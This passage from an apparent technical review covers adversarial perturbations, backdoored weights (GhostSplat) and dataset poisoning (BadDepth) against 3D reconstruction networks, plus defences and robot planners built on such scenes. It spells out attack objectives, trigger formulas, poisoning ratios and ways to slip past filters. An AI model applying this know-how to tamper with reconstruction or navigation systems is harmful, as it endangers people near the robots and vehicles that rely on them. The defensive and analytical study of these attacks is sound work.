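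Hiding the weights therefore gave DepthSplat almost no protection against an attacker who could query it often enough. The paper calls these attacks query-efficient but doesn't report the total number of queries. Its settings imply 800,000 for the attack that estimates a gradient, which runs for 10,000 steps with 40 random mixtures per step and two queries per mixture. The version without a gradient needs 400,000. At one query a second, the attacks would take about nine days and five days respectively for a single pair of photographs. A service could probably stop them by limiting queries per customer or looking for thousands of near-identical uploads.

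A slightly larger budget can do far more damage. In one RealEstate10K scene, the attack with an estimated gradient reduced DepthSplat's PSNR to 23.7 decibels with a budget of 2, 6.0 with a budget of 4, and 4.4 with a budget of 8. With a budget of 16, the renderings looked worse, but PSNR rose to 7.2 because they had turned almost completely white and the true photographs contained many near-white pixels.

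### Changes made for one network barely affect another

An attacker could avoid all those queries by computing the changes on a freely available network and hoping they also work on the target. Qiao's team tried every combination of the three networks on RealEstate10K. Each column below shows the PSNR after an attack designed for the network named at the top.

| Network tested | Clean | For DepthSplat | For NoPoSplat | For AnySplat |
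|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.09 dB | 6.82 dB | 20.32 dB | 20.10 dB |
| NoPoSplat | 22.50 dB | 22.36 dB | 8.82 dB | 22.02 dB |
| AnySplat | 18.94 dB | 18.15 dB | 17.86 dB | 10.20 dB |

An attack made for a different network lowered image quality by at most 1.1 decibels, compared with 8.7 to 14.3 for one made for the network itself. But LPIPS rose noticeably in some cases, for example from 0.228 to 0.406 when DepthSplat received photographs altered for NoPoSplat. The researchers didn't compare these results with random noise of the same strength, so it isn't clear how much of this damage is specific to the attack.

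This weakens the scenario Qiao and colleagues consider, in which an attacker publishes altered photographs and other people unknowingly reconstruct scenes from them. The attacker would have to guess which network those people will use. PoInit-of-View, which disturbs structure from motion, is less affected because many reconstruction methods depend on the same positioning software. The published tests also altered both input photographs together. A user who combined one of them with a clean photograph from elsewhere might get a usable scene.

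### A generator that attacks VGGT

VGGT predicts a point cloud, a depth map for each photograph and the camera poses in one pass. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents MVAP-G, a network trained to attack VGGT. MVAP-G takes a set of photographs and returns a faint pattern to add to each one. The attacker needs VGGT's weights to train MVAP-G but doesn't have to compute gradients when using it.

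The training objective is

minimise (1/|P|) Σ ‖p‖ + λ L_reg

The first term is the average distance of VGGT's predicted points p from the origin, so the attack is designed to collapse the whole scene into one spot. |P| is the number of points, and L_reg, weighted by λ, penalises changes that are easy to see or exceed the pixel limit. Training took about 20 days on one consumer graphics card. A module that exchanges information between the photographs keeps the patterns added to them consistent. Without this module, VGGT could partly recover the scene from the agreement between views, and the attack grew weaker as the number of photographs increased.

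The Chamfer distance measures the damage by pairing each point in one cloud with the nearest point in the other and averaging the distances between them. A higher number means the point cloud is further from the one VGGT builds from clean photographs.

| Test photographs | Random noise | One fixed pattern for all scenes | PGD, 20 steps per scene | MVAP-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 photograph | 0.505 | 0.556 | 1.584 | 1.611 |
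| COCO, 1 photograph | 0.534 | 0.565 | 1.535 | 1.566 |
| CO3D, 8 photographs | 0.671 | 0.671 | 1.958 | 2.011 |
| LLFF, 8 photographs | 0.941 | 0.980 | 1.817 | 1.857 |
| LLFF, 25 photographs | 0.982 | 1.043 | 1.925 | 1.910 |

MVAP-G matched or slightly beat an attack computed separately for each scene, except in the last row. It was trained on photographs from COCO and CO3D, and was about as effective on ImageNet and LLFF, which were not in its training data. The paper reports tests only on VGGT.

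MVAP-G's main advantage over PGD is speed, since it took 50 to 500 milliseconds for a set of photographs, while PGD took 25 to 200 seconds. Malicious software between a robot's camera and VGGT could therefore alter photographs while the robot was moving.

Song and colleagues describe the scores for random noise as negligible, but on LLFF they are about half as high as the attack's. A collapsed point cloud can't get much further from the clean one, so the Chamfer distance may level off near 2. It would then understate the difference between a somewhat distorted room and one collapsed to a point.

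The generator also damaged VGGT's depth maps and camera poses, though its training targeted only the points. The researchers attribute this to the layers that all three outputs share. They show the damage to depth and pose in figures, without a table of errors, so it is hard to say how far a robot's estimated position would move.

The altered photographs averaged a PSNR of 29.8 decibels against the originals. Changes capped at 8 on the 255-point scale can't lower PSNR below 30.1, so the cap must have been slightly higher. The main text doesn't state the cap, so a fair comparison with AdvSplat isn't possible.

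### The same failure in explicit and implicit scenes

IBRNet, GNT and MVSNeRF produce an implicit scene, while DepthSplat, NoPoSplat and AnySplat produce a list of splats and VGGT a list of points. Small changes to the photographs ruined the results of all seven, so implicit storage can't be the cause. All seven networks use a learned mapping from images to geometry that is differentiable with respect to the input pixels.

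An experiment on a network that uses both kinds of storage points the same way. Triplane Gaussian Splatting builds an object from one photograph by predicting an explicit point cloud and an implicit field of features, then combining the two into splats. Song, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Cloak*, wanted to stop people from turning copyrighted pictures into 3D models. They found the network's image features hard to disturb, so they targeted the point cloud:

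minimise CD(E(I + δ), P_target), with |δₚ| ≤ ε

E is the part of the network that turns the photograph into points, CD is the Chamfer distance, and P_target is a point cloud in the shape of letters or numbers. Reconstructing the altered photograph produced a ruined object that showed the chosen characters when viewed from one direction. In this network, the explicit part was easier to attack.

A more direct test, which neither team ran, would be to fit an ordinary NeRF and an ordinary splat scene to the photographs altered for AdvSplat or VGGT, using the correct camera poses. If the learned mapping causes the failure, both reconstructions should be nearly normal.

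### From image files to real cameras

For almost all of these results, researchers altered the digital image files just before the network processed them. An attacker in the street can't make a separate faint change to each pixel of a passing robot's camera images. The tests on IBRNet, the three splat networks and VGGT didn't include printing, rephotographing or compressing the altered images.

Some evidence comes from research on ordinary image recognition. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) recounts that researchers printed some early examples of whole-picture noise, photographed the prints and still fooled a classifier. To make such attacks more reliable, researchers usually optimise over many possible conditions at once:

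maximise the average of L(f(T(I + δ))) over random transformations T

*AdvScene* (2026) explains that each T changes the rotation, size, position or lighting. However, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that flat printed patches often fail when cameras view them from several directions. This is a serious obstacle to attacking 3D reconstruction, which always relies on views from several directions. The patches that Horváth and Józsa used against IBRNet avoided the problem by staying at the centre of every photograph and having different pixels in each one, which a sticker on a wall could not do.

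The clearest physical result for a pretrained network is a printed disc that Ding and colleagues placed under objects to mislead DUSt3R. They designed it to work in conditions that defeat faint noise. The disc is made of identical slices, so it looks almost the same from every side, and the network calculates similar camera directions for photographs taken from different places. Even slices of ordinary desktop texture caused errors. The team strengthened the effect by optimising the pattern with gradients computed through DUSt3R on simulated scenes with varied objects, backgrounds and viewpoints, regularly limiting the colours to ones a printer can reproduce. The disc also disrupted other pose networks, unlike the faint changes in AdvSplat, but anyone at the scene would notice its large, striking pattern.

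Compression could weaken the faint changes, though perhaps not those from AdvSplat's search over coarse patterns. JPEG also divides pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and it usually preserves coarse patterns more accurately than fine ones. The wavelet filter that Qiao and colleagues proposed against Poison-splat in *DefenseSplat* also preserves coarse patterns better. Averaging each block of two by two pixels would leave at least 85 per cent of the strength of any of the nine coarse patterns. Shrinking the picture can weaken a pattern more. VGGT reduces photographs to at most 518 pixels on the longer side, so a pattern added to a 4,000-pixel phone picture would be averaged over blocks almost eight pixels wide.

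A service could also run uploaded photographs through a general image-editing model before reconstruction. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that such models easily remove the faint patterns that artists add to their pictures to prevent misuse by AI. To make the patterns more durable, it suggests using coarse ones, as AdvSplat does. The study didn't involve 3D reconstruction, where the editing model might also introduce small inconsistencies between views.

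### Training a network on attacked photographs

The NeRFool study is the only one of these attack papers on generalizable NeRFs, splat networks and VGGT to test a defence. Fu and colleagues used adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to produce the right scene anyway:

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of L(θ, I + δ), with |δₚ| ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights. The team applied this either during GNT's original training on many scenes or during extra training on one scene. The table gives average PSNR in decibels, and the attacks use a budget of 8.

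| Network and stage | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNT, original training, 4 scenes | 25.4 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| GNT, extra training per scene, 8 scenes | 27.4 | 12.4 | 27.7 | 26.9 |
| IBRNet, extra training per scene, 8 scenes | 26.0 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 25.4 |

Extra training on attacked photographs removed nearly all the damage, while extra training on clean photographs alone made it worse. In a scene of a flower, training on clean photographs raised IBRNet's score on clean images from 25.9 to 27.1 decibels but lowered its score under attack from 15.1 to 12.3, perhaps because the network had fitted the clean photographs too closely.

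The per-scene version is hard to use in practice because it requires trustworthy photographs of the place and a separate training run. An operator who can provide both could fit an ordinary splat scene instead. Including adversarial training in the network's original training would protect new scenes as well, but it lowered GNT's image quality by about 1 decibel on clean photographs, and quality on attacked scenes was a further 2.4 decibels lower. For a network as large as VGGT, repeatedly attacking every batch of training pictures would also add much computation, and neither AdvSplat nor MVAP-G tried it.

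## Backdoors in downloaded reconstruction models

The attacks on pretrained networks described so far fit image changes to the network's existing weights. An attacker can also choose a fixed image pattern first and then train the weights to respond to it.

Altered network weights can affect every scene that people later build with them, whereas the false picture that Hong and colleagues built for a single viewpoint stays in one scene. If 500 people download a network and each reconstructs 20 places, one altered file can affect 10,000 scenes, and the attacker doesn't need to have seen any of them.

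Model files with backdoors are easy to publish. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The backdoor may also be in a part of the model the user doesn't expect, because many networks contain an image encoder that someone else trained. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes attacks in which one compromised encoder passes its backdoor on to every task built on it.

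### How GhostSplat works

*GHOSTSPLAT* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts a backdoor into networks that build a splat scene from two photographs. The attacker takes the public weights, trains them further and republishes them, perhaps as a new version. The altered network reconstructs scenes from ordinary photographs almost as well as before. The network adds false content to the scene when the photographs contain the trigger, a faint pattern of smooth waves.

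The trigger is the same for every photograph of every place:

T(I) = clip(I + ε Φ, 0, 1)

I is the photograph, Φ is the wave pattern, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and ε is the pattern's strength. The clip function keeps pixel values within their normal range. The main tests used ε = 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The false content needs a fixed place in the scene, so the attack ties it to a 3D point:

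P = c + (n + 0.35 (f − n)) d

Here c is the position of the first camera, d is the direction it faces, and n and f are the nearest and farthest depths in the network's range. With a range of 1 to 21 metres, P lies 8 metres in front of the camera. For each training picture, the software calculates where P would appear and paints the content there, so the content has the same position in space across all the pictures. Painting the content at the same spot within every picture instead made the backdoor fail completely.

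Training mixes three types of example.

| Photographs given to the network | Share of training | Picture it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 50% | The true view plus the false content |
| With a different pattern | 30% | The true view |
| Clean | 20% | The true view |

The loss is the average absolute colour difference between the rendered picture and the picture in the last column. The examples with a different pattern teach the network to ignore other disturbances. These examples may not matter much, since leaving them out lowered the success rate from 90 to 85 per cent in a test on 20 scenes, a difference of one scene. The software also randomly compresses, blurs and resizes the training photographs so that the trigger survives ordinary image processing.

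### How matching sets the depth

These networks estimate depth largely by matching features between the two photographs. For each pixel p and each candidate depth d, the network works out where that spot would appear in the second photograph and computes a score C(p, d) for how well the features match. It then takes a weighted average of the candidates:

depth(p) = Σ w(d) d

w(d) = exp(C(p, d)/λ) / Σ exp(C(p, d′)/λ)

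The second sum covers all the candidate depths d′. A small λ gives nearly all the weight to the best match.

Suppose a pixel on the blue van has only two candidate depths, the true one at 10 metres with a score of 5 and a false one at 30 metres with a score of 3, and λ is 0.5. The true depth gets 98 per cent of the weight, and the network places the van at 10.4 metres. If the trigger raises the false depth's score by 3 relative to the true one's, the false depth leads by 1 and gets 88 per cent of the weight, so the network places the van at 27.6 metres.

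Gao and colleagues state the condition for this reversal as

G ε ≥ C(p, d_true) − C(p, d_false)

where G, the gain, measures how strongly training has taught the network to favour the false depth when it sees the trigger. In the example, the gap is 2. With a gain of 100, a trigger strength of 0.02 closes it, and the main strength of 0.03 reverses it. With a gain of 10, the attacker would need a strength of 0.2, which anyone could see.

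The formula sets no minimum trigger strength, because an attacker can compensate for a fainter trigger by training the model to have a higher gain. However, a high gain may worsen the reconstruction of clean photographs. The formula also relies on scores changing in proportion to the trigger's strength and on training being able to produce the required gain.

Measurements inside one of the networks, MVSplat, support this account only in part. MVSplat assigns weights to 128 candidate depths. Averaged over 40 scenes, the trigger raised the combined weight of the five candidates nearest the target from 1.5 to 8.2 per cent. Equal weights would give them 3.9 per cent. The trigger clearly pulled the estimate toward the false depth, but that depth didn't dominate as it does in the example.

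### Success rates and false activations

The team tested three networks on scenes it had not used for the poisoning. The scenes came from RealEstate10K and from ACID, a collection of aerial coastline footage.

| Network and dataset | False content | Scenes tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixelSplat, RealEstate10K | Object inserted | 200 | 96% |
| pixelSplat, RealEstate10K | Region deleted | 20 | 100% |
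| pixelSplat, ACID | Object inserted | 13 | 77% |
| MVSplat, RealEstate10K | Object inserted | 40 | 75% |
| MVSplat, ACID | Object inserted | 20 | 67% |
| DepthSplat, RealEstate10K | Object inserted | 38 | 79% |

The trigger's pattern and strength varied between rows, so the table doesn't rank the networks by vulnerability. The perfect score for deletion comes from 20 scenes and is compatible with a true rate as low as 83 per cent.

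The inserted "object" is only a coloured region, and the attack succeeds if the colour stands out enough in a window of 64 by 64 pixels. A semi-transparent sign with softened lettering appeared in about 70 per cent of tests. The results do not show that the method could insert a convincing pedestrian.

The published rule for scoring deletions can't be quite right. It counts a deletion whenever the average brightness is below 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, which would include any ordinary grey wall. Gao and colleagues report no false activations on clean photographs, so they probably used a stricter rule.

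The backdoor for inserting objects was selective. In 200 scenes, the exact trigger never caused the original public weights to insert an object. With the altered weights, waves of a different spacing activated the backdoor in 1 per cent of scenes, and waves with swapped axes did so in 1.5 per cent. Waves shifted sideways by a quarter of a wavelength still activated it in 19 per cent. This selectivity mainly helps the attacker, because a buyer who tests the network on ordinary photographs will see nothing wrong.

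Someone rerunning the published tests might still notice the alteration in DepthSplat, whose structural similarity on clean photographs fell from 0.940 to 0.897. MVSplat's score fell only from 0.912 to 0.911.

The attack also failed mostly when the two cameras viewed the scene from directions about 21 degrees apart, compared with 7 degrees when it succeeded. Widely spaced photographs might therefore offer some protection, but they make reconstruction harder even without an attack.

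### Deleted obstacles

Deletion is the most relevant result for driving because it changes the scene's geometry as well as its colours. In every test scene, the trigger moved the surface at the chosen point further away, by a median of 1,200 per cent. With that increase, a van 8 metres ahead would appear to be 104 metres away, and route-planning software that relied on the scene could treat the space as free.

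Gao and colleagues showed that false depth can reach the data a vehicle would use. They did not connect the scenes to a planner, so they did not measure what the vehicle would do. Their test videos also show homes and coastlines, not roads.

### What the attacker must control

To use GhostSplat, an attacker must get the victim to install the altered weights, and must later insert the trigger digitally into the victim's photographs during capture, processing or transmission. GhostSplat does not test a printed or projected trigger.

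An attacker who can alter a robot's camera images still gains from altering the model's weights. A tampered camera driver could then add the GhostSplat pattern without any information about the scene, and the attacker chooses in advance what will appear. Qiao and colleagues' image changes of the same strength ruin scenes without altered weights, but they have to be computed for each set of photographs.

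The trigger can work when it is in only one of the two photographs. The false object appeared in 97 per cent of new views when both photographs were altered, 56 per cent when only the first was, and 5 per cent when only the second was, because the object's position depends on the first camera. A person who contributes one photograph to a shared reconstruction could therefore sometimes activate the backdoor, if the service already uses the altered weights.

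In runs of 4,000 steps, the backdoor worked only when a large share of the training examples carried the trigger. The attack failed completely at 5 and 10 per cent, but succeeded in 75 per cent of scenes when a quarter of the examples were poisoned and in 90 per cent when half were. A larger share also means more poisoned steps in total, about 1,000 at 25 per cent compared with 400 at 10 per cent, so longer training might make a smaller share work. Still, these results suggest that the attacker has to run the training, because slipping a few altered videos into a public training collection would not be enough.

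*BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack on networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. It requires less control because the attacker only has to publish a poisoned dataset and wait for a developer to train on it. In the poisoned examples, a car has a plain patch on its rear, and the matching depth map shows the background where the car should be. Poisoning 5 per cent of the examples was enough for a strong effect.

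The researchers measured the share of pixels on the patched car whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. This share averaged only 17 to 37 per cent for the four networks tested, across changes in angle, lighting and simulated weather. On unaltered photographs, the share for the whole picture stayed within about one percentage point of that for the clean networks. Guo and colleagues conclude that normal performance hardly suffered, but the root-mean-square depth error, which they also measured, rose by 37 to 60 per cent.

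A printed patch also worked on a real car, making the car disappear from the depth maps in the team's pictures. The team simulated the fog, frost and snow for this test too, and concedes that the patch is conspicuous. BadDepth shows that an object in the street can trigger a backdoor in a depth network, which some reconstruction systems use as a component. But BadDepth doesn't build a scene from several views, so it doesn't show that GhostSplat would work with a physical trigger.

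### Why a consistency check passes a false scene

A natural defence is to look for content that appears in one view but not in its neighbours. Suppose a check compares the same spot on a wall in five renderings, recording 1 for red and 0 for grey, and replaces each value with the median. If a false red sign appears in only one rendering, the values are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 and the check removes the sign. If the sign appears in all five, the median is 1 and the sign stays.

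Gao and colleagues found that taking a median over five views cut the success rate of an artificial one-view object from 100 per cent to zero, but left GhostSplat's success rate at 98 per cent.

They also prove a more general version. Let F be the class of splat scenes that the network can produce, and R(G) the set of pictures that scene G gives from some fixed viewpoints. The consistent sets of pictures are

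M = {R(G) : G in F}

The defence D replaces any set of pictures Y with the closest member of M. The network always produces a single scene from F, so its pictures already belong to M. Their closest member is themselves, at distance zero, and therefore

D(Y) = Y

The proof assumes that the defence and the network use the same class of scenes, that a closest member of that class exists, and that the defence finds it exactly. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it also applies to mistakes made by a network without a backdoor. If such a network gets the distance to a glass door wrong, it still produces one consistent scene, so the defence can't correct the error.

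The proposition does not cover defences that use other information, such as a clean reference scene or knowledge of what rooms normally contain. It also does not guarantee that the defence repairs inconsistent pictures. If there are only two views of a wall, one showing it as red and the other as grey, the closest consistent answer might be a pinkish wall rather than the true one.

In a separate test, the team tried to train in an object that would appear in one of two training views but not the other. It appeared in none of 11 new views, while an object present in both training views appeared in all 11. But the training views were only about 0.2 degrees apart, so splats whose colours vary smoothly with direction would look almost the same in both. The team acknowledge that a wider capture and finer directional colour might make the effect possible.

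Another simple check is to compare the reconstructed scene with the input photographs. A triggered photograph still shows the real room under a faint pattern, while the reconstructed scene contains the false object. A render from the first camera's position should therefore show a coloured patch near the centre that is missing from the photograph. To evade this check, the attacker would have to hide the object from that camera but show it to nearby ones, and the network failed to learn that sort of one-view illusion. Gao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

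### Defences tested on GhostSplat

The team tried seven defences on an altered pixelSplat network whose initial success rate was about 98 per cent.

| Defence | Success rate afterwards | Effect on clean scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Median over several views | 98% | Not reported |
| STRIP, which mixes other images into the input | Reduced, no figure given | Not reported |
| Neural Cleanse, which searches for the trigger | Found the wrong pattern | Not reported |
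| Filter for the trigger's waves | 0%, or 90% with a shifted trigger | 5.9 dB lower PSNR |
| Fine-pruning, which removes little-used parts of the network | About 90% | 11 dB lower PSNR |
| Gentle retraining on clean data | 60 to 80% | No loss |
| Aggressive retraining on clean data | 0% | No loss |

The filter targets a known pattern, so an attacker can evade it by choosing different waves. Neural Cleanse missed the faint pattern the attacker had used. It instead found a change that produced the false content but was larger than the whole pixel range.

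Only aggressive retraining, at three times the learning rate of gentle retraining, removed the backdoor without measurable harm to clean scenes. This result covers one altered network, and the team did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to survive retraining. BadDepth's backdoor survived five rounds of further training, though Guo's team did not vary the learning rate. People who download a finished network to avoid training it are also unlikely to have the data and hardware to retrain it.

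### Signed weights

A digital signature can expose changes to a model's weights, as it can for a finished scene file, and can show which developer released them. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue for signing shared models with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the developer's training software gets a short-lived certificate tied to its identity, signs the model and records the signature in a public log. The log makes it harder for a rogue employee to publish a model in the company's name without being noticed.

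This would stop an attacker from swapping the weights on a download server. It would not stop GhostSplat's attacker from signing a "new version" under their own name, so the user must also check that the name belongs to the original developer. A signature also doesn't help if the developer trained on poisoned data, as in BadDepth. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, says that checking a signed dataset likewise misses anything changed before publication.

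The signature also has to cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when the accompanying templates and configuration files are unsigned, which users can prevent by verifying the entire release. A format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, makes this possible with a signed list of cryptographic fingerprints, one for each file. For a reconstruction network, the signed release should include the code that prepares the photographs, since altered code could add the trigger.

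Model signing is only partly adopted. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that users must set up the signature checks themselves when they download one.

### Model files that carry code

A downloaded model can also be dangerous before it reconstructs anything, because some file formats store program instructions alongside the weights, and the computer may run them when it loads the file.

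INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15531* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a weakness in HashNeRF-pytorch, a NeRF program that loads saved models without adequate checks. An attacker needs local access, and the severity rating is low or medium depending on the scoring system. The advisory doesn't state that an attacker can run code. In July 2026, a proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance.

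A more serious flaw affected Hunyuan3D-1, Tencent's software for generating 3D objects. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Tencent Hunyuan3D-1 load_pretrained Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could run code with full administrator rights if a user opened a malicious file or page. Tencent has since fixed the flaw.

NCSC New Zealand recommends formats that store only weights, and loading options that reject everything else. These loading options can also have flaws. PyTorch, a general machine-learning framework that many reconstruction programs use, has a weights-only option, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a crafted file that could corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with that option on.

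A safe file format doesn't protect against GhostSplat, because its backdoor consists entirely of ordinary weights. Retraining the network doesn't help if code in a malicious file has already run.

### Trusted scenes and independent sensors

An operator could test a downloaded network on a place that already has a trusted 3D model, such as a laser-scanned test yard. This should catch a network that is generally inaccurate, but it would probably miss GhostSplat because the test photographs wouldn't contain the trigger.

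Comparing scenes during use is more likely to reveal a backdoor. NCSC New Zealand suggests comparing models trained on different data, so that a compromised one stands out. An operator could give the same photographs to a second reconstruction network from another developer. The trigger had no effect on the original pixelSplat weights in any of the 200 test scenes, so a clean network should show the van where the altered one shows empty space. However, the two networks must not share a compromised encoder, and their reconstructions of glass or blank walls will sometimes differ even without an attack.

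A laser scanner or radar would provide a check that doesn't depend on the photographs. If the network puts the van at 104 metres and the laser measures 8, the vehicle can brake for the nearer reading. This check works best for deleted obstacles and is less certain to catch inserted objects. The success score for insertions measures only colour, and in the MVSplat measurements the trigger moved the estimated depth only part of the way towards the target. A laser could expose that shift, but not a false colour on a surface at the right distance. Neither they nor Guo's team tested an independent sensor, and an attacker with a spoofing device could falsify the laser reading too.

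## How a false scene reaches a robot's position estimate and route

A robot compares camera images with its stored scene to estimate its position, and searches the scene for a path that avoids solid objects. A planted sign or a missing van causes a wrong movement only if it changes the position estimate or the path and no later step corrects the error.

### Turning a scene into obstacles

A planner has to know which parts of space are solid, and neither a NeRF nor a splat scene states this directly. Gomez Andreu, Martinez Cuenca and colleagues (2026), in *FOCI*, summarise the main approaches for NeRFs. One planner reads the density at a set of points on the robot's body and looks for a path that keeps the total low. Another, CATNIPS, treats the density as a cloud of randomly scattered particles. If Λ is the expected number of particles inside the robot's body at some position, the probability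 of a collision there is

P = 1 − exp(−Λ)

An expected count of 3 gives a probability of 95 per cent, and a count of 0.05 gives about 5 per cent. Neither calculation uses colour, so a false picture made only of view-dependent colour would not change the route. A false picture made of density near the camera could block the route.

For splats, Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues (2024), in *Splat-Nav*, treat each one as a solid ellipsoid that contains every point x with

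(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ 1

where μ is the splat's centre and Σ its covariance matrix. The surface lies one standard deviation from the centre. Renderers draw splats much wider than this, but the team found that the outer parts are almost transparent and that the smaller ellipsoids match the rendered depth better.

The formula also omits opacity. Unless the planning software filters by opacity, someone who can edit the scene file could add a splat too faint to notice in any rendering, and the planner would treat it as solid. Adaptive density control deletes such splats during fitting, but it doesn't run after the file is finished.

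A scene's rendered images can also disagree with its geometry without an attacker. *2DGS-Planner* (2026) shows a scene that looks right even though some of its splats lie far from the surface they help to draw. *GS-PRM* (2026) warns that rendered depth is not automatically a safe collision check either, and treats the link between rendered depth and collision safety as an assumption to test separately.

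### Safe corridors in Splat-Nav

Splat-Nav's planner first converts the ellipsoids into a grid of free and occupied cells, enlarges the occupied part by the size of the robot, and finds the shortest route through the free cells. It then places planes between the route and the nearby ellipsoids. The planes enclose a region with no ellipsoids in it, and a chain of these regions forms a safe corridor from start to goal. Finally, it fits a smooth Bézier curve with all its control points inside the corridor. A Bézier curve never leaves the region its control points span, so the whole path stays inside the corridor.

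To place the planes, the software has to know whether the robot, also modelled as an ellipsoid, touches a splat. It computes

K(s) = (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ [Σ₁/(1 − s) + Σ₂/s]⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁)

The two ellipsoids are apart exactly when K(s) is above 1 for some s between 0 and 1. For two spheres, this means the distance between the centres must exceed the sum of the radii. A rough search for s can falsely report a collision, but it can't miss one that is in the map.

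In simulation, the planner found a path for all 100 start-goal pairs in each of eight scenes, and every path stayed clear of the splats. The team measured clearance against the splats themselves because it had no accurate model of the real places, so these results provide little information about errors in the map.

The flights are better evidence. The paper's abstract reports 126 of them, including 120 in the main campaign, which tested each combination of four goals and three control methods ten times. The drone measured 37 centimetres diagonally and flew through a cluttered indoor course. The team had built the scene beforehand from the drone's own camera images, and a desktop computer did the planning.

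The drone avoided collisions in 119 of the 120 flights. In the remaining flight, it was estimating its position from the scene as it flew toward a keyboard. Its camera faced an edge of the course that few of the original photographs covered, and it flew past the keyboard. The flights show that a drone can navigate by a good splat scene in a room where nothing moves, but none of them used a falsified scene.

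### The control constraint in SAFER-Splat

SAFER-Splat acts later, between the pilot's command and the motors. Chen, Swann and colleagues (2024), in *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps*, give every splat outside the drone a safety value

h = d² − (r + m)²

where d is the distance from the drone's centre to the splat's surface, r is the drone's radius and m is an extra margin. The value is positive as long as the drone keeps its distance. The filter accepts an acceleration only if

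ḧ + (α + β) ḣ + αβ h ≥ 0

ḣ is the rate at which h changes, ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes, and α and β are positive constants. Near a splat, h is small, so the drone may approach only slowly. Of all the accelerations that satisfy this for every splat, the filter picks the one closest to the pilot's command. In open space, it leaves the command alone.

The team tested the filter in three real environments while a pilot repeatedly tried to fly the drone into obstacles. The drone never hit one, although it overstepped the limit by 1 to 4 millimetres in two of the environments. It built its scene in flight from camera images and depth sensor readings, and the team switched the filter on after 5 to 30 seconds of mapping. Because there was no stored file to replace, an attacker would have to deceive the sensors or tamper with the mapping software.

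The filter applies the same constraints to false splats as to real ones. A planted cluster would push the drone away from empty air, and a missing obstacle would impose no constraint. *Perception-Integrated Safety Critical Control via Analytic Collision Cone Barrier Functions* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2025) describes a filter that acts earlier by checking whether the drone's current velocity would lead to a collision. It produced smoother avoidance than SAFER-Splat in simulation, but it would still not react to a missing obstacle and would start to avoid a false one sooner.

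### CollisionSplatting and FOCI

Two planners from 2026 are faster or more flexible, but rely partly on penalties. *PolyMerge* (2026) explains that penalizing collisions can't guarantee that a planner avoids them, while imposing hard constraints can, at least for the obstacles in its map.

Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2026), in *CollisionSplatting*, made the degree of caution adjustable. Their measure of the distance between a splat and part of the robot is

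D = max(0, s² − n σ)

Here s² describes how far the splat's centre is from the robot's body, with 1 meaning that the centre lies on the body's surface. The uncertainty σ grows with the splat's size, and a larger n makes the planning more cautious. In simulation, raising n from 0 to 2 increased the smallest distance to a splat's centre by 53 per cent on average and made the path 23 per cent longer.

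The software discards splats that are both very faint and very large, because these are often stray matter. This would remove some invisible obstacles, but an attacker might exploit the filter to make the software ignore a visible one. A wall made of fifty overlapping layers, each with an opacity of 0.05, would block 92 per cent of the light and look solid in a rendering, but the filter could still discard every layer.

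In CollisionSplatting, colour can also influence the route. In the team's demonstrations, a robot arm and a four-legged robot received a photograph as their goal. The software rendered the scene from possible positions and chose one where the rendering resembled the photograph. A false picture in the scene could therefore send the robot to the wrong place along a path that avoids every obstacle.

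FOCI represents both the robot and the scene as Gaussians and adds up the overlap between each robot Gaussian and each scene Gaussian. Because the overlap depends on the robot's orientation, the planner can turn a long robot to fit through a narrow gap. Its paths for a four-legged robot in a simulated Stonehenge were 13 per cent shorter than Splat-Nav's, with almost the same computing time. The real robot also followed planned paths through narrow passages.

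Gomez Andreu and colleagues report that the planner occasionally returns a colliding path because it can allow some overlap to make movement smoother. It also treats a dense cluster of splats as solid matter, although splats also cluster at edges and lettering.

FOCI's published formula may have another weakness: it divides the total overlap by the number of splats in the whole scene, so extra splats far from the route make every real obstacle count for less. Poison-splat increased one room from 1.5 million splats to 7.1 million. If all the extra splats were away from the route, the collision penalty would fall to about a fifth, while the penalty for jerky movement would stay the same. The FOCI paper didn't test this, and an operator could counter it by adjusting the weights.

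### What a collision guarantee assumes

A guarantee from Splat-Nav or SAFER-Splat concerns the robot and the mapped obstacles. To extend it to the real place, the safety margin m has to cover three errors:

m ≥ e_map + e_position + e_steering

e_map is the furthest that any real obstacle extends beyond the mapped ones, e_position is the error in the robot's estimated position, and e_steering is how far the robot strays from its planned path. With errors of 5, 4 and 3 centimetres, a margin of 12 centimetres is enough.

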